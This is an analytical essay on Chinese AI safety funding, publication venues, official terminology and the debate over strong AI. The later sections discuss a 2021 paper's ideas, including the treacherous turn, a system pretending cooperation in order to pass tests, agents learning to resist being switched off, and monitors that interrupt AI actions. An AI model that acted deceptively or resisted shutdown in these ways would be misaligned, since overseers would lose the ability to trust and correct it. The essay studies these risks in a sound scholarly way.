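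General cybersecurity budgets are another possible source. Under *Cyberspace Security Governance: 2021 Project Guide* (2021), the ministry planned to spend 255 million yuan on 15 projects, nearly half of what it offered for the whole AI project that year. One of the guide's four areas was the security of new technologies and their applications. Such funding suits research on attackers much better than research on accidents.

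### Project 2019-ZD-01

The Chinese Academy of Engineering is a national body of senior engineers that advises the government. Its consulting project 2019-ZD-01 was titled "Strategic Research on the Safety and Indigenous Control of New-Generation AI". "Indigenous control" (自主可控) usually means that a country can build and run a technology without depending on foreign suppliers.

This project paid for *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), by Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues, including Huang Tiejun, the head of BAAI. The paper considers how strong AI might escape human control, a subject with no obvious connection to foreign suppliers. Liu and colleagues complain that Chinese universities and companies rarely thought about the safety of such systems.

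The academy's Chinese-language journal published the study in a group of papers under the project's title. In *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu Shiqiang and Wang Yongheng (2021) defined content security partly as making sure that information meets political, legal and moral requirements. In *Artificial Intelligence Security in Multiple-Unmanned System Cooperation*, Shi Wen, Wang Kaiwen and colleagues (2021) wrote about groups of unmanned vehicles, which they considered important for national defence. They thought research on the safety problems of such groups was still at an early stage.

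The academy could use the single word *anquan* to group the loss of control over strong AI with censorship and defence. This may have made an unusual subject easier to support, because officials already accepted the heading. It also makes such work hard to find, since the project's title doesn't indicate that it covers machines more capable than people. However, a consulting project pays for advice to policymakers, so it does not replace laboratory funding.

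Wu Wenjun, Huang Tiejun and Gong Ke (2020) reported in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* that the government, research institutes and companies had published ethical principles and begun projects on the technology needed to govern AI. Huang also co-wrote the strong AI study, so the two papers are not independent signs of interest.

### Concordia AI's judgement of state investment

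In January 2024, Concordia AI judged that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, either through the National Natural Science Foundation or through government plans and pilot schemes. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, reported this in *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). A grant programme on the safety and evaluation of generative AI had been announced only the month before, and it was too early to know whether it marked a change of policy.

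The foundation's programme on explainable AI and the ministry's 2020 task both seem to contradict this. They concern subjects that Toner and Acharya count as AI safety, and they began well before December 2023. If robustness counts as AI safety, the state did invest in AI safety before then.

It is less clear that the ministry's investment was major. Only one of the 75 tasks in its four guides was devoted to technical safety, and if the 2020 guide's money had been split equally among its tasks, that one would have received 4.5%. For comparison, Sixth Tone reports that in late 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, called for 10% of capital to go to safety, and that a group including Andrew Yao signed an international appeal for a third of research and development funding. Robustness also received money within broader tasks, which may have added up to more than the separate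 task received, but the amount cannot be calculated from the guides.

Concordia AI's statement is therefore convincing for research on alignment and advanced systems, its main concern, but too broad for research on robustness. Alignment entered official plans in 2023, when several large cities adopted measures to promote large models. According to Sixth Tone, some of these measures called for research on aligning general-purpose AI with human intentions. The foundation followed in 2024 with *Frontier Exploration of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, a special programme that includes research on AI governance and safety and aims for a "reliable and controllable" framework.

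### Conferences, journals and workshops

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers before accepting them. The table below covers 18 Chinese-affiliated works from the period. They are well-known or especially relevant examples, not a random sample, so they show where such work appeared but not how often. All are in English except the strong AI study. The last column gives the conference or journal's grade from the China Computer Federation, the national society for computer scientists. The highest grade is A.

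| Subject | Work | Published | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Momentum attack | CVPR 2018 | A |
| Robustness | Guided denoiser | CVPR 2018 | A |
| Robustness | Tsinghua robustness benchmark | CVPR 2020 | A |
| Robustness | Word substitution with HowNet | ACL 2020 | A |
| Robustness | *BERT-ATTACK* | EMNLP 2020 | B |
| Backdoors | *Neural Attention Distillation* | ICLR 2021 | Not listed |
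| Backdoors | Neuron pruning | NeurIPS 2021 | A |
| Backdoors | Attention relation graphs | IJCAI 2022 | A |
| Safe reinforcement learning | CUP | NeurIPS 2022 | A |
| Safe reinforcement learning | P3O | IJCAI 2022 | A |
| Safe reinforcement learning | RCRL | ICML 2022 | A |
| Reward learning | Shaping rewards | NeurIPS 2020 | A |
| Reward learning | Error bounds for imitation | NeurIPS 2020 | A |
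| Value alignment | Scout game | *Science Robotics*, 2022 | Not listed |
| Language safety | DiaSafety | *Findings of ACL*, 2022 | Companion volume |
| Language safety | COLD | EMNLP 2022 | B |
| Language safety | CDial-Bias | *Findings of EMNLP*, 2022 | Companion volume |
| Strong AI | Study for project 2019-ZD-01 | *Strategic Study of CAE*, 2021 | Not listed |

Eleven of the 18 papers appeared at A-grade conferences, which are large international meetings on machine learning, computer vision or language where most papers are not about safety. Their authors were writing for the same readers as researchers in California or London. This fits the evidence that Chinese groups took up adversarial examples in the form the topic already had abroad.

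None of the 18 papers appeared at a security conference, although most of the robustness and backdoor papers assume an attacker. Chinese groups did publish at such conferences. A team led from Zhejiang University, for example, presented TextBugger, an attack on text classifiers, at NDSS in 2019. Reviewers at security conferences tend to ask whether an attack works on a real product, while those at vision and machine learning conferences put more weight on results from shared datasets, which many groups could produce without access to a commercial system.

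Chinese-language journals provided an outlet for policy papers. The strong AI study proposes policies and reports no experiment, so NeurIPS would have been unlikely to accept it, but it suited a journal whose readers advise the government. The study is consistent with Toner and Acharya's search with Chinese keywords, which found no separate technical literature on safety. It suggests that someone who read only conference papers would miss part of the Chinese discussion of long-term risks, but not experimental work.

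Researchers who wanted to discuss safety in its own right could go to specialised workshops, small meetings attached to large conferences. AAAI had one called SafeAI from 2019, and IJCAI had one called AISafety when it met in Macao in August of that year. The Macao workshop gave Chinese researchers an international safety meeting they could attend without a long journey.

### Rankings and careers

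The China Computer Federation's list covers only full conference papers, not workshop papers. The federation describes the list as a recommendation and not as the sole basis for judging research, but many Chinese universities use it in their rules on hiring, promotion or graduation. Under such rules, a paper at AAAI's safety workshop may count for nothing, even though a full paper at the main conference has the highest value.

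The list does not mention safety, so any effect on the choice of problem is indirect. For a doctoral student who needs one A-grade paper to graduate, an idea for preventing side effects may be more original than a new defence against backdoors, but it is riskier. The student can test a backdoor defence on CIFAR-10 against half a dozen earlier ones, and reviewers can see at once whether it is better. To publish the side-effects idea, the student first has to build a test and convince reviewers that it measures something real, and there may be no earlier method to compare it with.

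Safe reinforcement learning fits this account. OpenAI released a standard set of test tasks in 2019, and by 2022 CUP, P3O and RCRL had all appeared at A-grade conferences. Presentation also seems to have mattered, since the paper on shaping rewards appeared at NeurIPS as a training method that reviewers could judge by the agents' scores.

The list is only part of the explanation. Chinese groups published at ICLR, one of the most respected machine learning conferences, even though the list omitted it. Researchers in other countries also need papers at leading conferences, even without a national list, so the same incentive must have discouraged some of them from studying side effects. Formal rules may have strengthened that incentive in China, but no direct comparison of researchers' choices is available to show by how much.

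Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who studies interpretability, estimated in a 2024 interview with Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he could not find enough funding, especially from companies. He said many of his colleagues did such research on their own initiative and in their own time, and he wanted them to know that it "won't hold their careers back".

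## Official documents: security, control and trustworthiness

The science ministry's calls for proposals shared much of their vocabulary with national plans and policy papers. Between 2017 and 2021, Chinese officials and state-linked experts wrote repeatedly about the risks of AI, mainly in terms of *anquan* (安全, safety or security), control and, later, trustworthiness. Some of the 2016 problems fit under these headings, but official documents had no term for others.

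### Two English words for *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and translators of Chinese policy often choose differently. In October 2018, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China had to ensure the *anquan*, reliability and controllability of AI. The English edition of the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, translates this as "security, reliability, and controllability". But the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) published an English text of the national AI principles in which almost the same phrase became "safety, reliability and controllability".

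The first article of China's 2021 ethical norms for AI also differs between English versions. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) lists the aims as "fairness, justice, harmony, and security". The list in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from an online collection of AI laws and policies, ends with "safety and security".

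Translating the term as "security" leads English readers to think of hackers and hostile states and miss the possibility that the drafters also meant accidents, such as a delivery robot knocking someone over. "Safety" covers accidents but leaves out cyberattacks and political stability, which Chinese officials often have in mind. Using both words covers the full range, but suggests that the drafters considered accidents and attacks separately, which they may not have done.

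Chinese researchers face the same choice when they write in English. Ren, Zheng and colleagues translated the word as "security" in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2020), which suits a survey of attacks. Wu, Huang and Gong used the word for self-driving cars in the Chinese version of their paper on ethical principles, citing a fatal crash in China in which a Tesla failed to recognise a road sweeper. Nobody had attacked the car, so "safety" is the only sensible translation there.

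According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), *anquan* is also part of the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity, and the balance between security and development is one of Xi's main themes. An official who supports "AI *anquan*" may therefore be thinking of car crashes, foreign hackers or online rumours.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan set national goals up to 2030 and made the science ministry responsible for the main AI research projects, which gave it more practical force than any of the later documents described here. It is not a law and imposes no penalties.

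Most of the plan is about growth, such as making the core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. But DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) includes a short section on supervising and evaluating AI *anquan*. The State Council wanted early warning of risks, systematic tests and a platform for certifying AI products. It told evaluators to look at complexity, uncertainty and interpretability, among other things. Elsewhere in the plan, it called for tools to evaluate the security of algorithms, and for basic research on machine learning that is easier to interpret and generalises better. By 2025, China was to be able to assess and control AI security.

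Interpretability thus had official support from the beginning. Generalisation is relevant to distributional shift, but the plan treats it as a way to make AI more capable, not to prevent accidents. Adversarial examples, backdoors and faulty rewards do not appear in the plan.

One passage in the plan goes beyond ordinary product testing and promises more study of international problems such as "robot alienation", which presumably means robots turning against the people who made them. The plan does not explain the term or connect it with any research task. Its stated priorities are AI's effects on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

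The State Council also wanted to use AI to improve public *anquan*. This part of the plan covers policing, counter-terrorism, food inspection and natural disaster warnings. A laboratory could therefore work on "AI and *anquan*" by making a surveillance camera better at recognising faces, without studying whether the camera's own software was safe.

### Tan Tieniu's lecture to lawmakers

In autumn 2018, Tan Tieniu lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the body that passes most Chinese laws. Tan was a professor of computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He told lawmakers what he thought they should do, but the lecture had no legal force.

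Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, said that China could benefit from AI only if its development was "secure, controllable, and reliable". He thought Chinese laws and risk management were lagging behind, and recommended new legislation and an open system of supervision. He listed poor generalisation, interpretability, reliability and security among the technical obstacles that kept AI from being really useful. He also named robust pattern recognition as a core technology China should develop, so he saw robustness partly as an industrial strength.

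Tan knew the international debate well. He mentioned OpenAI, the Asilomar AI Principles (23 principles that many AI researchers signed in 2017) and a report on malicious uses of AI that Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others had published that February. But he told the lawmakers it was a misconception that robots would rule the world within 30 years.

Tan used "controllable" in two senses. In "secure, controllable, and reliable", it means roughly that people can keep AI and its effects within limits. In his call for an "independent and controllable" innovation system, it means independence from foreign suppliers, and he cited the American ban on selling technology to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. A model that runs entirely on Chinese chips and software could be controllable in this second sense even if nobody could predict its behaviour.

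### The 2018 white paper on AI security

CAICT's "AI Security White Paper" of 2018 was also advisory, but it gave a much fuller account of what *anquan* covered. In DigiChina's translation (2019), CAICT divides the risks into six kinds:

- network risks, such as flaws in the software that developers use to build models;
- data risks, including biased or altered training data and leaks of private information;
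- algorithmic risks, such as defective models and "black boxes" that nobody can explain;
- information risks from AI that spreads or produces content;
- risks to society, mainly unemployment, but also harm to ethics and personal safety;
- risks to the nation, including its military and its political system.

CAICT also included useful applications of AI under the same heading, such as intrusion detection, censorship and monitoring of public opinion. "Security" is therefore the better translation for most of the paper, although a defective model may well cause an accident without an attacker.

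The white paper describes poor robustness, a lack of explainability and weak adaptability to uncertain environments as bottlenecks of deep learning, and recommends international research on them. It also presents work on AI security as lagging behind work on applications, and calls on companies and research institutes to study attacks and defences more deeply and build platforms for practising both. CAICT's first recommendation in a 2019 white paper on data security was to pursue development and security together.

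The 2018 white paper also mentions value alignment, in one sentence of its advice on ethics. CAICT recommended making AI more consistent with human values, avoiding an AI arms race between countries and sharing the prosperity that AI creates. It very probably took these ideas from the Asilomar principles, which contain all three and which the white paper mentions in its first chapter. In the ethics advice, CAICT presented them as aims for society to promote and did not turn alignment into a technical task.

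### Two sets of principles in 2019

BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019, together with Peking University, Tsinghua, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry group. The principles are voluntary, but the institutions behind them employed many of the researchers who published on robustness and safe reinforcement learning in these years. Under the principles, developers should make AI systems more robust, reliable and controllable. The principles also encourage continuing research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, a more direct reference to very advanced AI than the 2017 plan's "robot alienation". They describe qualities that a system should have but leave researchers to work out how to achieve or measure them.

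A month later, a national committee that the science ministry had set up that year published its own principles for "responsible AI". The Chinese Academy of Sciences translated *anquan* as "safety" in this document. The first principle is that AI should be harmonious and friendly to humans. The committee's link to the ministry gave its principles more official standing than BAAI's, though they too were general guidance.

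### The origin of "trustworthy AI" in China

According to the usual Chinese account, the computer scientist He Jifeng introduced the idea of trustworthy AI (可信人工智能) to China in November 2017 at a Xiangshan Science Conference, part of a long-running series of meetings for leading scientists. He Jifeng is known for research on proving that software meets its specification.

The date and place appear to be right. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) lists meeting S36 of the series, in November 2017, as the Chinese entry in a table of ethical statements on AI, and attributes to the meeting the view that trustworthy AI has human, information and physical elements. But this brief entry was written more than seven years later, and it does not establish that nobody in China had used the term before. The 2017 plan, published four months before the meeting, does not contain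 the term. Wu, Huang and Gong wrote in English that the plan aimed for "trustable and reliable" AI, but the corresponding sentence in their Chinese version has only the word for reliability. He may well have been the first to promote the term in China, but the evidence is thin.

*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) traces the idea to trustworthy computing, which the US National Science Foundation had supported since 2001 under a series of similar names. Computer scientists in this tradition wanted systems to stay dependable when parts failed or someone attacked them. Wing argues that this is harder with AI because its behaviour is probabilistic and some desirable properties conflict. He Jifeng was probably extending the same tradition, given his background in software.

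In Europe, the term became known mainly through ethics and regulation. An expert group appointed by the European Commission defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and in April 2019 published guidelines with seven requirements. He's meeting took place well before then, so he could not have taken the term from the guidelines.

The 2021 white paper is a different matter. CAICT wrote it with JD Explore Academy and published it in July 2021. The preface refers to the AI principles that the G20 countries had adopted in June 2019, and to the place of trust in European and American policy. It then lists the qualities that trustworthy AI should have, which are close to the European requirements:

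| European guidelines, 2019 | CAICT and JD, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Controllable |
| Technical robustness and safety | Reliable |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy protection |
| Transparency | Transparent and explainable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Diversity and tolerance |
| Accountability | Clear responsibilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | – |

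The match is too close to be a coincidence, especially as CAICT presented the paper as a way to put an international consensus into practice. MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021) called the CAICT paper China's first high-profile white paper on the subject, and noted that most such initiatives had begun in America or Europe and that trustworthy AI was one of the most technical.

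In their white paper, CAICT and JD named stability, explainability and fairness as the central issues. They recommended methods such as federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. They also proposed more legislation, insurance for commercial AI and caution in research on artificial general intelligence. The white paper was not binding, but the methods it recommended were specific enough for a laboratory to work on.

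Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the European Commission's own expert group, called the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and accused the group of helping companies to look ethical, as *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) recounts. Some philosophers agree that nobody can properly trust a machine, because it has no feelings and cannot bear responsibility, while others have adapted theories of trust to include AI. The objection matters less if "trustworthy" is a label for properties that engineers can test, which is mostly how CAICT and JD used it.

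### Human control in the 2021 norms

The national committee behind the 2019 principles published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* on 25 September 2021. The norms apply to anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, and they consist of six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones. In practice they were official advice. CSET points out that they include no penalties or means of enforcement. AGORA lists them as proposed but not enacted, although their final article put them into effect on publication.

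Under the heading of controllability and trustworthiness, the committee wrote that people must be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction and stop a system at any time, and that AI must "always" remain under human control. The AGORA translation has "meaningful human control", a phrase used in international debates on autonomous weapons, but the Chinese text has no equivalent of "meaningful". The two translations also differ on whether people have the right to "suspend" a system or to "terminate" it.

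The norms give people a right to stop a system. Research on interruptibility addresses a closely related question, which is how the system responds to being stopped. An agent that receives reward for finishing a task receives none while it is switched off, so it may learn to keep people away from the switch. A rule that people may use the switch does not prevent this, so engineers have to change the reward or the training method to remove the agent's incentive to resist.

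Control and trust are also in some tension. The review that recounts Metzinger's objection describes an argument by the philosophers Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi that explainable AI can't directly create trust, because explanations are a form of monitoring and trusting someone means not monitoring them. By that reasoning, people who must always be ready to stop a system control it without trusting it. The committee saw no conflict and put both aims in one heading, presumably because it used "trustworthy" to mean dependable.

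Under Article 12, the most technical article, developers should make algorithms more transparent, interpretable, reliable, controllable, resilient, adaptable and resistant to interference. Over time, AI should become verifiable, auditable, traceable and predictable. Other articles cover biased data, emergency plans and malicious use.

Formal ethics reviews came later, under trial rules that China issued in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*. An earlier draft generally required a follow-up review of approved projects at least once a year.

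### Official terms for the 2016 problems

The table gives the nearest official term for each problem on the 2016 list and for three related subjects. A dash means that neither the 2017 plan nor the 2021 norms contains a comparable term.

| Problem | Nearest official term | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | – | – | – |
| Reward hacking | – | – | – |
| Scalable oversight | Human control (人类控制) | 2021 norms | How to check more decisions than people have time for |
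| Safe exploration | – | – | – |
| Distributional shift | Adaptability (自适应性) | 2021 norms | How a system should recognise unfamiliar conditions |
| Adversarial examples | Resistance to interference (抗干扰能力) | 2021 norms | Whether the interference is deliberate |
| Interpretability | Interpretability (可解释性) | 2017 plan, 2021 norms | What counts as a good explanation |
| Value alignment | Consistency with human values | 2018 white paper | How to measure it |

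Human control only loosely matches scalable oversight as Amodei and colleagues described it. Suppose a content filter makes 100,000 decisions a day and its operators have time to check 1,000. They meet the committee's demand for control if they can switch the filter off, even though they can check only one decision in a hundred.

Official documents have gaps on side effects and reward hacking because they mostly assume that the designer has set the right goal, and focus on whether the system will pursue it reliably and without interference. The 2021 norms include advice to users of a product to avoid unintended damage to others, but don't treat this as a property that engineers should build into an agent. Safe exploration is missing because the committee's emergency plans are for products already in use, while exploration can cause harm before there is a product.

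### Whether policy steered research

The problems named in official documents only partly match those that researchers studied most, which suggests that official language did not by itself determine research topics. Robustness had an official name and a large literature, while reward hacking had neither. But Chinese output on interpretability lagged despite official support from 2017, and Chinese groups published several new algorithms for safe reinforcement learning in 2021 and 2022 even though it had no official term.

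The dates also make it less likely that official documents steered research on adversarial examples. Tsinghua's momentum attack appeared in October 2017, three months after a national plan that did not mention the subject, and was funded by older grants. The field already existed when CAICT first recommended research on attacks and defences in 2018, and a Tsinghua team had won an international contest in both.

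Official documents may then have helped the research to grow. In a 2018 report, the think tank CAICT proposed platforms for practising attack and defence, and in 2020 the science ministry offered funding for one. The ministry could plausibly have taken the idea from CAICT's report in those two years, although other advisers could also have suggested it.

The history of "trustworthy AI" is harder to divide into policy and research, because the same people and institutions took part in both. In May 2019, two years before the white paper, China Daily reported that Zhang Bo's institute at Tsinghua would do more basic research on "third-generation AI", partly to build trust and prevent malicious behaviour by AI models. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a survey on how to turn principles into practice, was published in October 2021, three months after the white paper. Many of its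 authors worked at JD, whose research arm had co-written the white paper. The survey may have followed the policy, but JD's researchers are at least as likely to have contributed the same ideas to both.

Publication dates can't show who advised whom beforehand. Tan was a scientist who briefed lawmakers, and Huang Tiejun led BAAI while writing about national ethical principles, so official documents could contain researchers' ideas before those researchers had published them elsewhere. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) similarly traces China's later policy interest in the dangers of the most advanced AI to the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

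## What researchers said: essays and surveys on strong AI

In January 2018, Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued in the China Computer Federation's magazine against trying to build strong AI (强人工智能), meaning AI at or above human level in all areas. Huang Tiejun of Peking University, who became the first head of BAAI later that year, replied in the next issue.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) summarise both essays in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. By their account, Zhou wrote that recent progress had come from weak AI, which handles one kind of task at a time, and that mainstream researchers were not aiming for strong AI. He found the prospect of strong AI worrying and advised against actively pursuing it. Huang answered that people could not confine themselves to weak AI, because nothing could stop the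 evolution of intelligence. He also thought science still had to answer some ultimate questions, such as how consciousness arises in the brain.

Huang co-wrote this summary with six others, so it is hardly a neutral account of his opponent. But Zhou took a similar position in his own words at a forum on human and artificial intelligence, which Zhao Weijie recorded for a Chinese science journal in *Inspired, but not mimicking* (2022). Zhou said AI researchers wanted to make "intelligent tools that obey and help humans". He saw no need to create self-conscious organisms that might disobey or even replace people.

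The argument began before the exchange. In February 2015, a Chinese translation of an American blogger's essay on superintelligence spread widely on the messaging service WeChat. William Wang (2015), in *Singularity Theory*, a column in the same magazine, asked whether such ideas were science or junk science. Huang had published a newspaper essay on "super brains" in January 2015. Two years later he sat on a panel in Beijing about whether more data and deep learning would lead to general AI, according to Huodongjia's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017).

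### Tools, brains and abstention

Zhou and Huang disagreed partly about where strong AI would come from. In his 2015 essay, as Logogram recounts, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to approximating the human brain in hardware or in a simulation. In his view, machine components could be faster and more precise than neurons, and a "super brain" could run without rest, cooperate with others on any scale and improve itself. Huang expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. He was mostly hopeful, but admitted that people might meet angels or devils.

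Zhou had little faith in copying the brain. Biological neurons send brief pulses, and researchers had spent half a century trying to use the timing of such pulses in computing. At the 2022 forum, Zhou called the success of the resulting algorithms "very limited". Gu Yong, a neuroscientist on the same panel, doubted that anyone could map all the connections among a human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons within 50 or even 100 years. His colleague He Sheng thought that even a complete map might not be enough, because scientists with a full map of a zebrafish's much simpler brain would still not know how to read what the fish remembered.

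These are good reasons to doubt Huang's route to strong AI, but they don't rule out other routes. Zhou himself liked to compare AI with aircraft, which people built after watching birds but which fly differently. A machine could likewise match human abilities without resembling a human mind. Strong AI might also emerge from work on useful tools, in which case deciding not to pursue it would offer less protection than Zhou hoped.

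Abstaining also works only if most of the capable groups do it. If Huang was right that the process is unstoppable, researchers who abstain because they worry about strong AI would leave it to those who worry less. Yet Huang later acted as if people could influence the pace. According to Logogram, in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4.

Other members of the 2022 panel took positions between the two. Tan Tieniu, who had lectured lawmakers on AI in 2018, thought a machine with all of human intelligence was "neither possible nor necessary" and did not want it to become a major research direction. Fu Xiaolan, a psychologist, replied that a machine meant to live among people as a counterpart might need self-consciousness to respond properly to their emotions. Gu suggested that a self-driving car could use some ability to recognise other drivers'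 intentions, and a robot arm could use a model of its own joints, without either needing full consciousness.

### The 2021 paper on strong AI

The 2021 paper takes Huang's side of this argument and discusses how people could make strong AI safe. Its seven authors, all at Peking University, wrote it for a Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project. They complain that Chinese universities and companies seldom attended to the subject, and admit that China lagged behind the international frontier.

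Liu and colleagues name three sources of risk. The first is that nobody can interpret the models. If a diagnostic system doesn't show which symptoms led to its answer, a doctor knows only how often it has been right and can't tell whether something has interfered with it. The second is unreliable algorithms and hardware. They mention a European rocket launch that failed because a number was too long for the hardware, and the "flash crash" on Wall Street, which they blame on a false assumption in the trading software. The third is that people can't control a machine with autonomous consciousness. Such a machine might write the rules of its own evolution and improve itself until people no longer understood it.

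Logogram finds that these three sources roughly correspond to assurance, robustness and specification, DeepMind's three categories of safety problem. The first two comparisons are reasonable, but the third is loose. A specification problem begins when the designer chooses a goal badly, while the 2021 paper is mainly about a machine that acquires a will of its own.

The paper then proposes assessing strong AI's capability, motivation and behaviour. Capability reaches a critical point when computers can design AI themselves. The question about motivation is whether a machine that has become conscious and more able than people would still obey them. Behaviour is the hardest to assess, because a machine that can plan may choose a different strategy once it is in use. Liu and colleagues conclude that good behaviour in early tests doesn't show that a system will be reliable later.

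Suppose, for example, that an examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is only pretending to be cooperative. A trustworthy system and one waiting for a better opportunity would both pass all 1,000 tests, so the examiner should still put the chance at 10% afterward. Only evidence that differs between the two cases would help, such as evidence of the system's internal plans. Interpretability is therefore essential to the scheme, and it is the first remedy in the paper. But the paper contains no measurements or thresholds for any of the three dimensions, so a laboratory couldn't have used it to test a model.

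The other remedies for the research stage are to constrain a system's basic values and to standardise models, training, datasets and safety requirements. The authors say that once strong AI is in use, people should prevent human errors and attacks, choose the system's motives carefully and give it human values. They also recommend international cooperation and training more specialists, especially in China. Some of the standardisation has little to do with safety. The authors explain that standard building blocks and training methods would let chip designers speed up common calculations, but this could also bring strong AI closer.

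### What the paper borrowed and what it added

Much of the argument comes from two popular books, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*.

| Idea | Source | Use in the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| A landscape of human abilities, with a rising sea of tasks that computers can do | Hans Moravec, by way of Tegmark | To describe capability |
| The "treacherous turn", when an AI that has seemed obedient becomes strong enough to stop obeying | Bostrom | To describe motivation |
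| People as employers who can't fully monitor their agent | Bostrom | To describe behaviour |
| Four ways to choose a machine's motives | Bostrom | As a remedy |
| Giving a machine human values | Bostrom | As a remedy |

The four ways to choose a machine's motives are to write down rules or goals, to limit its ambitions, to start from a system that already has good motives and make it more intelligent, and to give the machine a procedure for working out its own standards. Liu and colleagues repeat the main objections to several of these. For instance, a machine whose goal is to keep people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. This is very close to reward hacking, although the paper doesn't use the term.

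*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had much less influence on the paper. The paper mentions it once, in a sentence about foreign interest in the subject, and attributes it to an OpenAI team, although only some of its authors worked there. No part of the paper is organised around any of its five problems. The paper's main ideas come from books about superintelligence, which Amodei and colleagues had tried to keep separate from the subject of accidents.

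The paper's own contribution is mainly about brain-like machines and trusted computing. Huang had worked on brain-like machines for years, and the authors expected them to become the hardware for strong AI. Because these machines carry information in pulses, the paper suggests that certain sequences of noise could change a machine's answer without changing the timing of the peaks and troughs, which would make them adversarial examples for a different kind of computer. The suggestion is specific and testable, but the authors didn't test it.

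Trusted computing, which Liu and colleagues compare to an immune system, usually means checking that a computer runs only software that nobody has tampered with. A machine that had learned the wrong goal would pass this check, because it would still be running the software its developers had installed. Liu and colleagues therefore also want to monitor what the machine does. Explicit rules would forbid certain individual actions, and a monitor would follow the sequence of actions and interrupt the machine if the sequence conflicted with human values.

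A nursing robot that is allowed to hand a patient one painkiller at a time could obey that rule and still kill the patient by handing over ten in an hour. A monitor that tracks the sequence of actions could stop the robot after the second or third painkiller, provided that someone had specified how many are safe. The proposal is sensible for dangers that people have foreseen, but like a cost function in safe reinforcement learning, it can miss the others. Logogram likens this part of the paper to later research on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even when nobody trusts them.

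### Whether the paper is confused

Logogram calls the paper "rather meandering" and conceptually confused in places. For example, the authors advise basing strong AI on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn new tasks, and expect this to make models easier to interpret. But nobody could yet explain the important mechanisms inside ordinary deep learning models, and a more abstract mechanism might well be harder to understand.

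The paper's use of "consciousness" is a more serious problem. It identifies autonomous consciousness as what makes a machine uncontrollable, yet one of its proposed remedies is to explore how strong AI could develop autonomous consciousness as people do. Logogram suggests that the word sometimes means the ability to learn efficiently and sometimes means something like awareness of one's situation combined with hidden plans. That would remove the contradiction, but readers have to supply the distinction themselves.

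The section on human values also seems inconsistent. It presents evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give a machine values and adds that reinforcement learning could help it accumulate them. It then says that reproducing the way people acquire values would be extremely difficult and would work only in a simulation of a whole brain. Logogram reads this as "a ramble of some related thoughts". Bostrom's book suggests a simpler explanation. It treats evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and copying human value formation as separate options, each with its own objections. The Peking University authors appear to have condensed the three options into two paragraphs, where they read like stages of one plan, and left out most of the objections to the first two.

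The criticism is therefore largely fair, though some of the confusion comes from how much the paper compresses. The paper is better understood as an introduction for officials to a foreign debate than as a research programme. Its references support this reading, since none of the 23 is a technical paper on adversarial examples, although Chinese groups had published many by then. The journal's website lists about 23,800 visits to the paper and no citations. Such counters miss many citations, but researchers don't seem to have used the paper as a starting point for experiments.

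### Third-generation AI

Zhang Bo, the head of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, divides the history of AI into three generations, according to Logogram. The first was expert systems, which followed rules written by people and were rigid and limited. The second learns from data and can do far more, but it lacks robustness, explainability and controllability. A third generation would combine the strengths of both by using knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power.

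On this account, adversarial examples result from a defect in deep learning itself. A road-sign classifier trained only on photographs may rely on small patterns unrelated to what a stop sign is, so a few stickers can make it misclassify the sign. A third-generation system might also store the facts that a stop sign has eight sides and the word "stop" on it, and use them to avoid labelling such an object a speed limit sign. But the program must first recognise the eight sides, and if it uses a neural network for that, an attacker can try to fool this network instead. Adding written knowledge can make some mistakes easier to catch, but it doesn't by itself remove the weakness.

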